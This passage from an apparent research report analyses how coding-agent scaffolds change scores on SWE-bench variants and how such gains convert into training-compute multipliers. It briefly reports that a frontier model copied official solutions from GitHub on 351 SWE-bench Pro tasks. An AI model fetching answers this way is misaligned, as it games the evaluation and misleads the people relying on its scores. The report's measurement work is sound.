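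The syntax check raised the score by 3 points by stopping a small mistake from leading to a series of others. Slightly over half of the runs on the full benchmark contained at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the unresolved Lite issues by cause. In that classification, repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4%, even with the check in place. Another 52% came from patches that implemented the wrong solution or one that was too narrow, which better editing tools would not prevent.

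In Agentless, the model writes the old code and the new code, and the scaffold finds the old code in the file by matching the text, so edits don't need line numbers.

### Keeping the history short

In a loop, each command and its output become part of the next prompt, so the prompt keeps growing. Much of it soon becomes outdated, for example when the model changes a file it has already read. SWE-agent keeps the last five outputs in full and shortens each earlier one to a single line, but keeps all of the model's thoughts and commands. It scored 18.0% with this form of context compaction and 15.0% with the full history.

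Yang and colleagues say that the shorter history removes outdated information and allows more steps. Their experiment doesn't separate the two effects, and the extra steps would matter less with a larger budget. Agentless doesn't need compaction because each model call starts with a new prompt.

### Running tests and choosing a patch

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) gives an example of how running code helps an agent fix its mistakes. An issue in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, suggested a line of code that used an undefined variable. The agent, Devin, copied the line, ran the tests, saw the errors and corrected the code. With only a single call, the model would have submitted the faulty line.

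None of the SWE-agent experiments removed the ability to run code, so they don't show how much it contributes. The Agentless experiments come closer, because Xia and colleagues added the tests to the selection step one kind at a time:

| How Agentless chooses among its patches | Issues resolved, out of 300 |
| --- | --- |
| Vote for the most common patch | 77 |
| Vote after running the project's existing tests | 81 |
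| Vote after running those tests and a reproduction test | 96 |
| A perfect choice, if any patch is correct | 126 |

The existing tests help little because they passed before the fix, so they mainly detect bugs that the fix introduces. The reproduction test checks for the reported bug. To produce it, the model writes up to 40 candidate tests. The scaffold discards those that don't reproduce the bug in the original code and keeps the most common of the rest.

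Generating more patches helped very little without good tests. Agentless resolved 80 issues with four patches and its normal selection method, slightly more than the 77 it resolved by voting among 40. Going beyond 40 patches did not improve its results, since voting selects whichever patch is already most common. Codex showed the same pattern of small gains from extra samples without good tests on HumanEval.

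Many of the reproduction tests were wrong. For 213 issues, the model wrote a test that reproduced the bug, but only 94 of these tests passed when Xia and colleagues applied the developers' own fix. The other 119 would have rejected a correct solution. Agentless limits the damage by ignoring the reproduction test if no patch passes it, a safeguard Reflexion lacks. A wrong test in Agentless therefore causes harm mainly when it accepts a wrong patch and rejects a correct one.

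Agentless also can't revise its diagnosis or its patches after a failed test. *PatchPilot* (2025) describes this as a limitation of the design and contrasts Agentless with agents in which the model plans the work. In SWE-agent, however, the model can go back to searching after a failed run.

### Devin's 13.86%

Cognition published Devin's score in March 2024, before either of these papers came out. It ran Devin on a random quarter of the full benchmark with a limit of 45 minutes per issue, and Devin resolved 79 of 570 issues, or 13.86%. Cognition compared this with Claude 2's scores of 1.96% with BM25 retrieval and 4.80% when Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files.

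The comparison changes both the model and several parts of the scaffold. Claude 2 answered once, using files chosen for it. Devin opened files itself, ran code and revised its work, and Cognition doesn't say which models it used. Part of the 12-point difference may therefore come from a better model. Cognition acknowledges that neither baseline is strictly comparable. It also reports that 72% of Devin's successful runs took over ten minutes, and takes this as a sign that iteration helped. This is weak evidence, because a run may also take that long if its steps are slow.

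Aschenbrenner assumes that Devin ran on GPT-4 when he compares it with GPT-4 alone. The 23% at the top of his range for Devin probably comes from a separate experiment in which Cognition gave Devin the benchmark's hidden tests for 100 issues. Cognition says that result is not comparable with other SWE-bench scores. SWE-agent provides better evidence for a gain of roughly the size he had in mind, because the rise from 1.31% to 12.47% was measured on the full benchmark with the same model, GPT-4 Turbo.

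### GPT-4 from 2.7% to 28.3%

In August 2024, OpenAI noted that GPT-4's scores on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval scaffold to 28.3% with an agent called CodeR. OpenAI concluded that evaluations of a model's risks need to be repeated as scaffolds improve, even if the model stays the same.

The figures that Xia and colleagues collected match this range. Out of 300 issues, GPT-4 with retrieval resolved 8 (2.7%) at a cost of $0.13 per issue, and CodeR resolved 85 (28.3%) at $3.34 per issue. The lower score is for a single model call with BM25, so the range runs from almost no scaffold to one of the strongest available at the time. SWE-agent scored 18.0%, about 15 points above the single call and 10 below CodeR.

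Different teams submitted these leaderboard results, so the range is not a controlled measurement. The teams used several versions of GPT-4, and each set its own budget. Picking the highest and lowest of many entries also tends to exaggerate the scaffold's effect. Since Xia and colleagues list CodeR as closed-source, outsiders could not remove its parts one by one to see where its extra ten points came from.

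### How current agents differ

Scaffolds have since become more varied. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and compared them on 12 aspects of their design. One of these is how each agent controls its work:

| Control | Agents | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed pipeline | Agentless | The scaffold runs set stages in order |
| User-driven loop | Aider | The user chooses the files, and the scaffold runs checks and asks the model to repair errors |
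| Simple loop | SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode | The model chooses each action after seeing the last result |
| Loop in phases | AutoCodeRover, Prometheus | The scaffold moves the model through stages with different tools |
| Tree search | DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools | The scaffold explores several alternative actions |

The categories overlap, and 11 of the 13 agents combine at least two basic patterns, such as a simple loop inside each stage of a longer process. A setting in Moatless Tools determines whether the same agent runs in a simple loop or in a Monte Carlo tree search like the one in LATS.

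Tree search is harder on a codebase than on a HumanEval function, because each branch needs its own version of the files. Moatless Tools tracks the changes in memory. DARS-Agent resets its working environment at each branch and repeats all the earlier actions, which takes more computation as the tree grows deeper.

The number of tools ranges from none in Aider, where the user does the searching, to 37 in Moatless Tools. But every agent that lets the model act on its own can read, search, edit and run code, which suggests that developers agree on the basic capabilities a coding agent needs. Rombaut found much less agreement on how to manage a long history, with seven methods of compaction among the 13 agents.

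Rombaut chose not to run benchmarks. He argues that published scores can't show which design is best, because the agents use different models and the model matters more than the scaffold. He also had to leave out closed products such as Claude Code and Cursor.

Rombaut cites one experiment on testing, by Chen and colleagues (2026). They used a minimal scaffold and changed the prompt to make the model write more or fewer tests of its own. The results moved by at most 2.6 percentage points, which looks inconsistent with the 5 points that reproduction tests added to Agentless. Rombaut suggests that tests may matter mainly when the scaffold acts on them, for example by rejecting patches that fail. Newer models may also need the tests less often.

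Fixed pipelines are still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes models that NVIDIA trained partly on software repair. It evaluates them with a version of Agentless that has a simpler search stage, so that the models can devote more of their reasoning to the repair.

### What mini-SWE-agent leaves out

The SWE-agent team also built mini-SWE-agent, the small scaffold that the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard uses to compare models. It gives the model a shell and runs a simple loop. The model has to search, view and edit files with ordinary shell programs, because the scaffold has no special commands for these tasks. Whether to write tests is up to the model.

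In July 2025, the SWE-bench team reported that mini-SWE-agent had reached 65% on Verified with about 100 lines of Python. Its design is close to that of the plain shell agent that resolved 11.0% of Lite with GPT-4 Turbo a year earlier. Verified is easier than Lite, but the gap is far too small to explain the rise. SWE-agent with GPT-4 scored 18.0% on Lite and 22.4% on Verified, so most of the rise must come from better models. In the comparison that Xia and colleagues published for Verified in late 2024, the best system scored only 49.0%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

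The SWE-agent features that helped GPT-4 Turbo most were those that compensated for its weaknesses. The model made errors when editing through the shell, read through too many search results and became confused by old output. A newer model that handles a shell well relies less on special commands, but it still needs a way to open files, edit them and run code, which mini-SWE-agent provides through one tool.

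Special tools can even cause attempts to fail. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) ran models with tools from SWE-agent, and some models often failed because they did not call the tools correctly. They note that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others. A shell may be a safer choice because models' training data contains many shell commands.

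A more elaborate scaffold might still improve on the 65%. Brand and Denain cite a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7 with a custom scaffold, but only comparing scaffolds on the same model can show how typical that gain is. Some of the improvement on Verified may also come from models having seen the fixes in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated.

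A scaffold's measured gain therefore depends heavily on the baseline. A comparison with a single call includes the gain from being able to open files and run code, while a comparison with a shell loop measures only what the rest of the design adds. For GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, being able to open files and run code added 8 points, and the rest of the design added 7. For recent models, the first gain is probably much larger than the second.

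## How much the scaffold matters when the model is held fixed

Comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 mostly compare working agents with each other, so they don't measure the gain from being able to open files and run code. On versions of SWE-bench, the scores of two agents with the same model can differ by less than 1 percentage point or by more than 30.

### The reported gaps

Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15 points. Epoch considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a benchmark, especially for weaker models.

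*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent research, collects published scores for the same models in different scaffolds. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell, and 63.2% in SWE-agent, which has additional tools.

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds that all ran GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite. The best resolved 147 of the 300 issues, and the other four resolved between 102 and 119.

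Chen, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution*, tested their own scaffold, iCat-agent. It runs two agents in parallel, one writing the patch and the other writing tests for it. The first agent sees the test results but not the test code, so it can't tailor the patch to the tests. If the issue description is vague, a third agent explores the codebase first. With the model held fixed, iCat-agent's gains over other scaffolds ranged from 3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified to 18.5 on SWE-bench Pro.

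*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites the widest gaps, which come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL typically runs each model both in a scaffold made for the benchmark and in a general-purpose one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose scaffold. For o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the gap was nearly 48 points.

The most carefully controlled comparison is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Two of the models scored almost the same in all three scaffolds.

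| Source | Benchmark | Model | Scaffolds compared | Scores | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Verified | GPT-5 | Worst and best | – | up to 11 |
| Epoch AI | Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | Worst and best | – | up to 15 |
| Guo and colleagues | Verified | GPT-4o | SWE-agent, Agentless | 23.2%, 38.8% | 15.6 |
| Guo and colleagues | Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent with tools | 52.8%, 63.2% | 10.4 |
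| Guo and colleagues | Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent with tools | 64.9%, 72.4% | 7.5 |
| Guo and colleagues | Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands | 76.8%, 77.6% | 0.8 |
| Hao and colleagues | Lite | GPT-4o | Worst and best of five | 34.0%, 49.0% | 15.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | mini-SWE-agent, iCat-agent | 75.8%, 79.4% | 3.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Verified | GPT-5-mini | mini-SWE-agent, iCat-agent | 56.2%, 64.6% | 8.4 |
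| Chen and colleagues | Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent, iCat-agent | 43.7%, 62.2% | 18.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Pro | GPT-5.4 | mini-SWE-agent, iCat-agent | 59.1%, 67.4% | 8.3 |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent, xAI's own scaffold | – | 14–16 |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Verified, small subset | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HAL's general-purpose scaffold, SWE-agent | 34%, 68% | 34 |
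| Dan and colleagues | Pro V2 | GLM-5.3 | Worst and best of three | 95.6%, 96.6% | 0.9 |
| Dan and colleagues | Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | Worst and best of three | 96.0%, 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Dan and colleagues | Pro V2 | Inkling | Worst and best of three | 84.1%, 91.6% | 7.5 |

### Mismatched settings

Many published comparisons change more than the scaffold. Guo and colleagues warn that the scores they collected come from runs with different model versions, reasoning settings and retry budgets. They list Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33.6% in SWE-agent and up to 53.6% in other scaffolds, a range of 20 points. But the 33.6% run dates from June 2024, and at least some of the others used a newer version of the model from October 2024. Without the June run, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%.

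Reasoning effort can matter more than the scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with extended thinking and 74.4% with medium effort. This 2.4-point difference is three times the gap between mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, a much larger scaffold.

Comparing the same two scaffolds on successive models avoids some of these problems. SWE-agent with tools beat mini-SWE-agent by 10.4 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4 (73.2% against 67.6%). The shrinking gap is consistent with newer models depending less on special commands, but three pairs of published scores are too few to establish a trend.

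Epoch's own upgrade has the same problem. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI changed the scaffold, the environments the code runs in, and the token limits it uses for Verified. It then retested key models and reported that performance had improved significantly. Because it made all three changes at once, the improvement doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold alone. If the old token limits had been cutting runs short, for example, part of the improvement would come from extra inference compute. Epoch's default graph now leaves out the older scores.

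The upgraded scaffold is still a simple loop, with a reminder after each step of how many tokens the model has left. It has a shell and two editing tools. Epoch chose these tools because they match Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming interfaces and because other developers often adopt them. This may reduce the tool-calling errors that Brand and Denain saw when some models used SWE-agent's tools.

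Network access can also change a score. When Dan and colleagues were revising SWE-bench Pro, they found that a frontier model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 points on the public set of 731, almost as much as iCat-agent's largest gain. That gain compares a new run with a score from the public leaderboard, so it is reliable only if the two runs had similar conditions. Chen and colleagues used the same limits as SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, $3 and 250 steps per issue, but other conditions may have differed.

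### Scaffolds tested by their own authors

Chen and colleagues also had a stake in the result. A team knows its own scaffold best and can keep adjusting it until it works well, while the baselines usually get less attention. On Pro, iCat-agent also beat a Claude Code baseline with GPT-5.4, by 67.4% to 61.1%, and cost $1.49 per issue against $2.67. But Chen and colleagues built this baseline themselves from Claude Code's development kit, with a central agent directing several specialised ones, and ran an OpenAI model in it. Most people run Claude Code with Anthropic's models, so the result is weak evidence about the ordinary product.

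The smaller gains on Verified are easier to believe. With MiniMax M2.5, iCat-agent resolved 37 issues that mini-SWE-agent missed, and missed 19 that mini-SWE-agent resolved. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The difference is probably real, but it is only 18 issues out of 500.

Hao and colleagues had a similar interest in showing that hand-designed scaffolds can be improved, because their system, ReCreate, builds scaffolds automatically. It runs an agent on about 20 practice tasks, has a stronger model study the records of its successes and failures, and changes the prompts, tools and memory accordingly. With GPT-5-mini on Django issues from Verified, ReCreate scored 60.2% and the best of three hand-designed methods scored 58.8%, a difference of three issues. On SymPy issues, the scores were 63.6% and 61.8%, a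 difference of one issue.

Gains can come from ordinary fixes. In one of their examples, agents often committed their changes (saved them to the project's version history) before submitting, which left the grading program with an empty patch. Adding a step to check the patch before finishing raised the pass rate by over 2%.

### Five scaffolds and 184 issues

Hao and colleagues compared five scaffolds that all used GPT-4o. Together, the scaffolds resolved 184 issues, 37 more than the best one alone, but only 52 of these were resolved by all five. Hao and colleagues therefore conclude that much of what looks like a limit of the model is a limit of the scaffold.

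However, the 37 extra issues may exaggerate the effect of design, because a model run twice in the same scaffold will often resolve different issues. Agentless generated correct patches for 30 more issues than it resolved, all from GPT-4o in a single scaffold. To separate design from luck, one would have to compare the five scaffolds with five runs of the best one.

The total of 184 also assumes that someone can tell which scaffold produced the right patch. Like pass@k, it is an upper limit.

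### Scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues cleaned up SWE-bench Pro by repairing or removing 480 of its 731 public tasks, many of which had tests that rejected correct solutions. This left 642 tasks. They then ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling at their highest reasoning settings in three scaffolds. One was mini-SWE-agent, which stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, don't have this 30-second limit and have special tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each of the nine combinations of model and scaffold had 50 minutes per task, and together they produced 5,778 outcomes.

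Only one of the six comparisons between scaffolds for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 showed a significant difference, with Kimi K3 scoring 1.7 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, scored 84.1% in Pi, 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 91.6% in OpenCode.

To find how much each factor contributed, Dan and colleagues counted every solved task as 1 and every failure as 0, and divided up the variance of these outcomes:

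| Source of variation | Share of variance |
| --- | --- |
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Scaffold | 0.29% |
| Scaffolds suiting some models better than others | 0.36% |
| Remaining variation between runs | 65.0% |

The average scores alone are enough to approximate the small shares. The agents solved 93.9% of tasks overall, so the total variance of the outcomes is 0.939 × 0.061, or about 0.057. The three scaffolds average 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%, with a variance of about 0.00016, or 0.3% of the total. The three models average 96.2%, 97.1% and 88.5%, with a variance of about 0.0015, or 2.6% of the total.

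The scaffold had a larger effect on token use, though only for some models. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every scaffold.

The models also kept much of their working style when the scaffold changed. Inkling always spent 42–51% of its time reading and searching, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 spent at least 30% of theirs on testing, building and checking code. With scaffold, language and length of run held constant, testing after the last edit roughly doubled a model's odds of solving the task. The stronger models already tested their work without a scaffold that required it, which may be why the scaffold made so little difference to them.

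High scores also leave little room for a scaffold to improve results. GLM-5.3 failed fewer than 5% of tasks in its worst scaffold, so even a perfect scaffold would have gained less than 5 points. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 points, compared with 7.5 across all tasks.

Odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks, allow a fairer comparison between high and low scores. Inkling's odds were 5.3 in Pi and 10.9 in OpenCode, about twice as high. In the GPT-4o scores on Verified that Guo and colleagues collected, Agentless's odds were also about twice SWE-agent's, but the gap was 15.6 points. A similar improvement in odds can therefore be half as large in points on an easier benchmark.

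### Scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Gundlach and colleagues got a very different result from HAL's data, which cover 18 models and eight benchmarks, including SWE-bench and tests of web browsing and scientific programming. HAL's general-purpose scaffold makes the model take every action, such as searching the internet, by writing and running Python code.

They measured how well scaffolds and models explain the score that a run achieves at a given price. Their starting point was this regression:

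logit(score) = constant + b × log(price) + benchmark effect

Price is the cost of the model calls, and the benchmark effect accounts for differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The logit of a score p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Changes near 0% and 100% count more on this scale, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

Price and benchmark alone explained about half of the variation, with an adjusted R² of 0.519 after a penalty for the number of terms in the regression. Gundlach and colleagues then added a term for each model to this regression and, separately, a term for each scaffold. The scaffold terms raised the adjusted R² more, so they concluded that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do. Adding both sets of terms, in either order, gave similar results. They describe the work as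 a first pass, and had Claude Opus carry out and review the data analysis under their guidance.

The scaffold also changed which models came out ahead. Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Between two scaffolds on GAIA it was 0.17, so a random pair of models had only a 58% chance of keeping its order. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the order mostly stayed the same. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, the correlation between rankings under the benchmark's own scaffold and under Claude Code was negative. That result is less reliable because the Claude Code runs covered only a few models, all of them Claude models.

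Rankings can also change on very little evidence. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service benchmark by 27 points. Each score came from only 15 tasks, so the difference is four tasks.

### Why the two studies reach different results

The two studies disagree partly because they analyze different kinds of variance. Dan and colleagues divide by the variance of individual outcomes, nearly all of which comes from differences between tasks and between runs. The HAL analysis uses average scores for whole benchmarks, which removes most of that variation. In the nine average scores from Pro V2, models account for about 80% of the variance, scaffolds for 9%, and scaffolds suiting some models better than others for 11%. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of scaffolds on medical tasks, counts both of the last two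 as the scaffold's share, which here would be 20%. Dan and colleagues' scaffold share of 0.3% therefore makes scaffolds sound much less important than they are. But models still account for about nine times as much variance as scaffolds, whether the calculation uses individual outcomes or average scores, so this difference doesn't explain why the HAL analysis put scaffolds ahead.

The range of scaffolds explains more. Pi, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are all suited to coding, and a model can do the whole job in any of them. HAL's general-purpose scaffold has to work on eight very different benchmarks, and is a much weaker choice for fixing bugs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* gives four HAL scores that show the effect:

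| Model | SWE-agent | HAL's general-purpose scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 46% | 12% |

The two scaffolds' scores differ by 34 points with either model, and the two models' scores differ by 22 points in either scaffold. By the method that Dan and colleagues used, the scaffold would account for only about 12% of the variance in outcomes here, even though the better scaffold doubles one model's score and nearly quadruples the other's. The model would account for about 5%. The same method can therefore rank either the model or the scaffold first, depending on which models and scaffolds are compared.

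Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many of their results depend on using HAL's general-purpose scaffold as the baseline. They note that many of the other scaffolds would look far better still against a baseline without tools. They also warn that a scaffold made for one benchmark may overfit to it and do worse elsewhere.

The range of models should have the opposite effect. HAL's 18 models cover several generations and prices, while the three models on Pro V2 all solved most of the tasks, so models should explain more on HAL. Controlling for price probably hides part of their effect. If an expensive model scores higher by exactly the amount its price predicts, the regression attributes the whole difference to price. Scaffolds also affect price through the number of tokens they use, so the control hides some of their effect too. The regression therefore compares value for money, which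 can rank models and scaffolds differently from accuracy.

The regression also favors scaffolds, because most of them appear on only one benchmark. The term for such a scaffold only has to fit scores on that benchmark, while a model's term has to fit its scores on every benchmark, even if the model is good at coding and poor at browsing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which divides up the variance on an agent leaderboard, found the same imbalance. Its scaffold estimates were among the least stable when it left out one combination of benchmark and scaffold at a time.

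The two findings are therefore compatible. A recent, strong model scores about the same in any good coding scaffold, while a weaker one may gain or lose several points. A scaffold badly suited to the task can halve either model's score.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, falls between the two. Guo and colleagues looked at 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst score was 13.6 points. GPT-5.3-Codex ranged from 64.7% to 78.4%. Changing the model within one scaffold could matter more. In Terminus 2, the score rose from 35.2% with GPT-5 to 64.7% with GPT-5.3-Codex. These are leaderboard entries from different teams, so the settings may again differ.

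### From 100 times cheaper to two years of progress

Gundlach and colleagues found that, in some cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Their earlier work estimated that algorithmic progress makes a given level of performance about ten times cheaper each year, or 100 times cheaper in two years. They therefore say that switching scaffolds can be worth roughly two years of model progress in the strongest cases. At that rate, a saving by a factor of F equals log₁₀(F) years of progress.

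The factor of 100 may not come from the scaffold alone, although the arithmetic is correct. To find it, they drew a price-performance frontier for each scaffold, a curve through the runs that gave the best accuracy for their price, and compared the prices of two scaffolds at the same accuracy. Each curve can include many models, so the cheaper run may use a different model from the expensive one. For example, a small model in the specialist scaffold might match a large one in the general-purpose scaffold. The user does save money, but part of the saving comes from the small model's lower price. When they moved the same model between scaffolds, the results were mixed, and some models on GAIA cost more after the switch.

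The result also depends on starting with a poor scaffold. Someone who already uses the specialist one can't make the hundredfold saving. That saving can equal two years of price declines, but it happens once and doesn't speed up progress in later years, whereas prices keep falling each year for as long as the trend lasts. Gundlach and colleagues say their data don't go back far enough to show whether scaffolds have been improving over time.

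The term "model progress" can also overstate the result, because the calculation uses only the rate at which existing performance gets cheaper, while newer models can also do tasks that earlier ones could not do at any price. A scaffold that cuts the cost of a 50% score by a factor of 100 doesn't necessarily let the model reach the scores of models released two years later. It could do so only if accuracy kept rising as the user spent the savings on more attempts or longer runs.

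The number of years is much smaller when both scaffolds are good. If price is proportional to token use, the halving that Dan and colleagues saw with Kimi K3 is equivalent to log₁₀(2), or 0.3 years (less than four months). For GLM-5.3, the difference between 3.7 and 3.5 million tokens per solved task is equivalent to about nine days.

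## Turning a score gain into a training-compute multiplier

Gundlach and colleagues could convert a price saving into years of progress because they had an estimate of how fast AI gets cheaper. Converting a score gain into training compute similarly requires a separate estimate of how many points the plain model would have gained from a larger training run. The arithmetic is easy with that estimate, but for scaffolds the estimate is usually missing.

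### The definition and two shortcuts

Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model with training compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of a model with the same training compute and the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to score p*.
4. The CEG is C′/C.

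Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 40% alone and 50% in a scaffold. If the same kind of model needs 5×10²⁴ training operations to reach 50% without a scaffold, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5.

The definition assumes compute-optimal training, in which the developer divides compute between model size and training data in the best way. If the larger plain model was trained on too little data for its size, it will score lower than it should, and the technique will look better than it is. The extra compute must also go into general training, because training on tasks like the benchmark's would raise the score much faster. Some model families improve faster with compute than others, so each CEG applies to one family.

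Step 3 is the difficult one because nobody trains a new frontier model just to measure a scaffold's benefit. Davidson and colleagues estimated C′ from published scores rather than their own experiments, using two shortcuts.

The first gives a lower bound. If a small model with the technique outscores a larger plain model, C′ must exceed the larger model's training compute, provided that plain scores rise with compute. AlphaCode is a useful example because the size and training data of every model in the family are public. A 300-million-parameter version solved 7.5% of its programming problems with fine-tuning and answer-selection techniques, while a 1-billion-parameter version solved 6.7% without them. The larger model took about six times as much compute to train, so the CEG is at least about 6.

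The second shortcut assumes log-linear scaling, in which every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. If the technique adds g points and tenfold compute adds s points, then

CEG = 10^(g/s)

Davidson and colleagues applied this calculation to a method of training a verifier, a model that checks solutions to maths problems. The method added about 8 points. Without a verifier, a model with roughly 200 times as much training compute scored 20 points higher than the smaller model. That is 8.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the CEG is 10^(8/8.7), or about 8. Their procedure calls for baseline scores at three or more scales, to check that a simple curve fits, but this estimate uses only two.

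### "More than 10" for LATS on HumanEval

Their summary of results has three entries for scaffolds in their narrow sense, but only one, the tree-search scaffold LATS, has a CEG. They did not have enough data for the other two. The 5–30x range that Aschenbrenner cites is therefore very weak evidence about scaffolds in particular.

The LATS estimate uses the first shortcut. In the LATS paper, GPT-3.5 with the scaffold outscored plain GPT-4 on HumanEval. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train, so the CEG is more than 10.

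OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of either model. Davidson and colleagues use common estimates of 2×10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 2×10²⁴ for GPT-3.5. But for a different technique in the same paper, they assume a range of 3×10²³ to 2×10²⁴ for GPT-3.5, and the LATS estimate uses the top of that range. Using the bottom raises the bound from 10 to 67. If GPT-4's compute also varies over Epoch AI's range of 8×10²⁴ to 4×10²⁵, the bound could be anywhere from 4 to 133.

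The models probably differ in more than compute. If OpenAI used better methods or data for GPT-4, a model built like GPT-3.5 would need more than ten times the compute to match it, and the bound would be too low. If GPT-3.5 was trained more heavily on programming, relative to its size, than GPT-4, the bound would be too high. Davidson and colleagues warn about comparisons between different model families, but they name only two of their estimates as affected, neither of which is the LATS estimate.

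The comparison also requires GPT-3.5 with LATS to beat plain GPT-4, which it did not do in the reruns by Kapoor and colleagues. Those reruns therefore give no lower bound, but the second shortcut still gives an estimate. The table shows this estimate for each set of scores, again assuming that GPT-4 had ten times the compute.

| Source of scores | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 in LATS | GPT-4 | CEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
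| LATS paper | 46.9% | 83.8% | 80.1% | 13 |
| Kapoor and colleagues, April 2024 setup | 73.9% | 80.4% | 89.6% | 2.6 |
| Kapoor and colleagues, June 2023 versions | 75.2% | 77.4% | 86.5% | 1.6 |

The multiplier in the second row, for example, is 10^(6.5/15.7). These multipliers are uncertain because compute is uncertain and each slope comes from only two models. Still, under the same compute assumption throughout, better baselines reduce the multiplier from 13 to about 2.

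### 400 for LATS on HotpotQA

Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate for LATS using the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA. The baseline is ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and looking things up. With GPT-3.5, ReAct scored 32% and LATS 71%, a gain of 39 points. For the slope, they used results from *FireAct*, a 2023 paper by Chen, Shu and colleagues, in which GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with plain prompting. With the same assumption of a tenfold difference in compute, the CEG is 10^(39/15), or about 400.

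They call this estimate very uncertain because it fits a line through two data points. The formula also extends that line to 2.6 times the distance between the two models, where nobody had measured how a plain model would do. Changing one input at a time shows how loose the result is:

| Change | CEG |
| --- | --- |
| None | 400 |
| Use LATS with lookups from the start, which scored 61% | 86 |
| GPT-4 had 4 times GPT-3.5's training compute | 37 |
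| GPT-4 had 67 times GPT-3.5's training compute | over 50,000 |
| True gain is 26 points | 54 |
| True gain is 52 points | 2,900 |

The 71% score comes from a version in which the model first answers from memory and can look things up only if that fails. The last two rows reflect sampling error. Zhou and colleagues tested on 100 questions, so if the two scores are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 26 to 52 points.

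Part of the gain also comes from information the plain model lacked, because LATS received feedback from the environment on whether each answer was right. A larger training run would not supply that feedback, so expressing its value as training compute is misleading.

### Why the slope matters so much

Modest errors in the slope produce large errors in the CEG because the slope is in the exponent. The table shows the CEG for three gains and three slopes.

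| Points per tenfold compute | Gain of 5 points | Gain of 10 points | Gain of 20 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

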